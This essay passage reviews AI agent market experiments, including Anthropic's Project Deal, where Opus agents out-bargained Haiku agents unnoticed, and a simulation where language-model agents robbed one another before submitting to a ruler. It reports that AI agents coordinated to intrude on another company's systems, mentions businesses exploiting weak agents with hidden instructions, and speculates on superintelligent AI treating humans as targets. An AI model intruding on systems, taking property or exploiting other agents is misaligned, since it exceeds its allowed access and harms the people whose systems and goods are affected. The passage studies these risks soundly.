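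Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings, but didn't carry out the deals. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
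| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is perfectly balanced | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so an owner with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of that on each deal. In the most striking example, one seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

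The owners hardly noticed, rating the fairness of both models' deals almost identically. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets without revealing which models had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, though the group is also too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. Outside an experiment, people would see only one set of results and would find it even harder to notice a disadvantage.

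Owners couldn't make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less. Anthropic cites a contrary 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that an owner's prompts and demographic characteristics do affect how well an agent performs. It also cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose conclusions about model size and negotiating ability are similar to its own.

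The volunteers were colleagues at Anthropic, which made the agents and did not try to make the market especially competitive. Businesses with more at stake might exploit weak agents more thoroughly, for instance by feeding them hidden instructions. But competition among buyers can protect a seller. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 because several buyers wanted it.

The danger to people who live off their property would depend on what they own. Shares in a large company have a public market price, which leaves an agent little to negotiate. Every house or plot of land is different, so bargaining matters more. If a family sold a $400,000 house at the same proportional disadvantage as a Haiku seller, it would lose about $53,000. An agent acting entirely in the family's interest could still lose this money to a more capable agent. Nobody would have stolen anything, and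 the family might think it had got a fair price.

### Agents that could steal

The agents in Project Deal could trade or walk away, but could not rob one another. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues let language-model agents farm, trade or rob one another in a simulated world. The agents robbed one another at first, but eventually submitted to a single ruler and lived mostly in peace. The paper compares this with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's account of how people would escape a lawless state of nature.

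The result superficially resembles Henry Thompson's game, in which a dominant AI protects people so that it can tax them. But the models were trained on a lot of writing about Hobbes, so the agents may have been repeating a familiar story instead of working out what would benefit them. All the agents could also grow food, so the simulation doesn't show how strong agents would treat weak ones that had nothing to offer.

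In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that many OpenAI agents had coordinated and intruded on another company's systems outside simulations. AI agents may therefore not respect other people's property, even if their developers meant them to be helpful.

The agents in the market experiments had no wealth of their own to protect. When Opus got a better price for the bicycle, the extra $27 went to the employee selling it. An employee named Mikaela told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, which was the closest any agent in Project Deal came to owning something. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in its office on Claude's behalf. An AI that could keep its earnings might care whether property was secure, as Assadi hopes, or might see human owners as an easy target, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The experiments can't show which is more likely, because their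 agents had no earnings to keep.

Developers had also trained the AI traders to serve people, and in these markets the traders worked for human owners who wanted the goods. They were far from able to do all productive work, so they still depended on people in ways that a superintelligence might not. To find out whether AI would keep trading with people it had no use for, researchers would need to test an AI that could manage without people, and by then it might be too late to act on the result.
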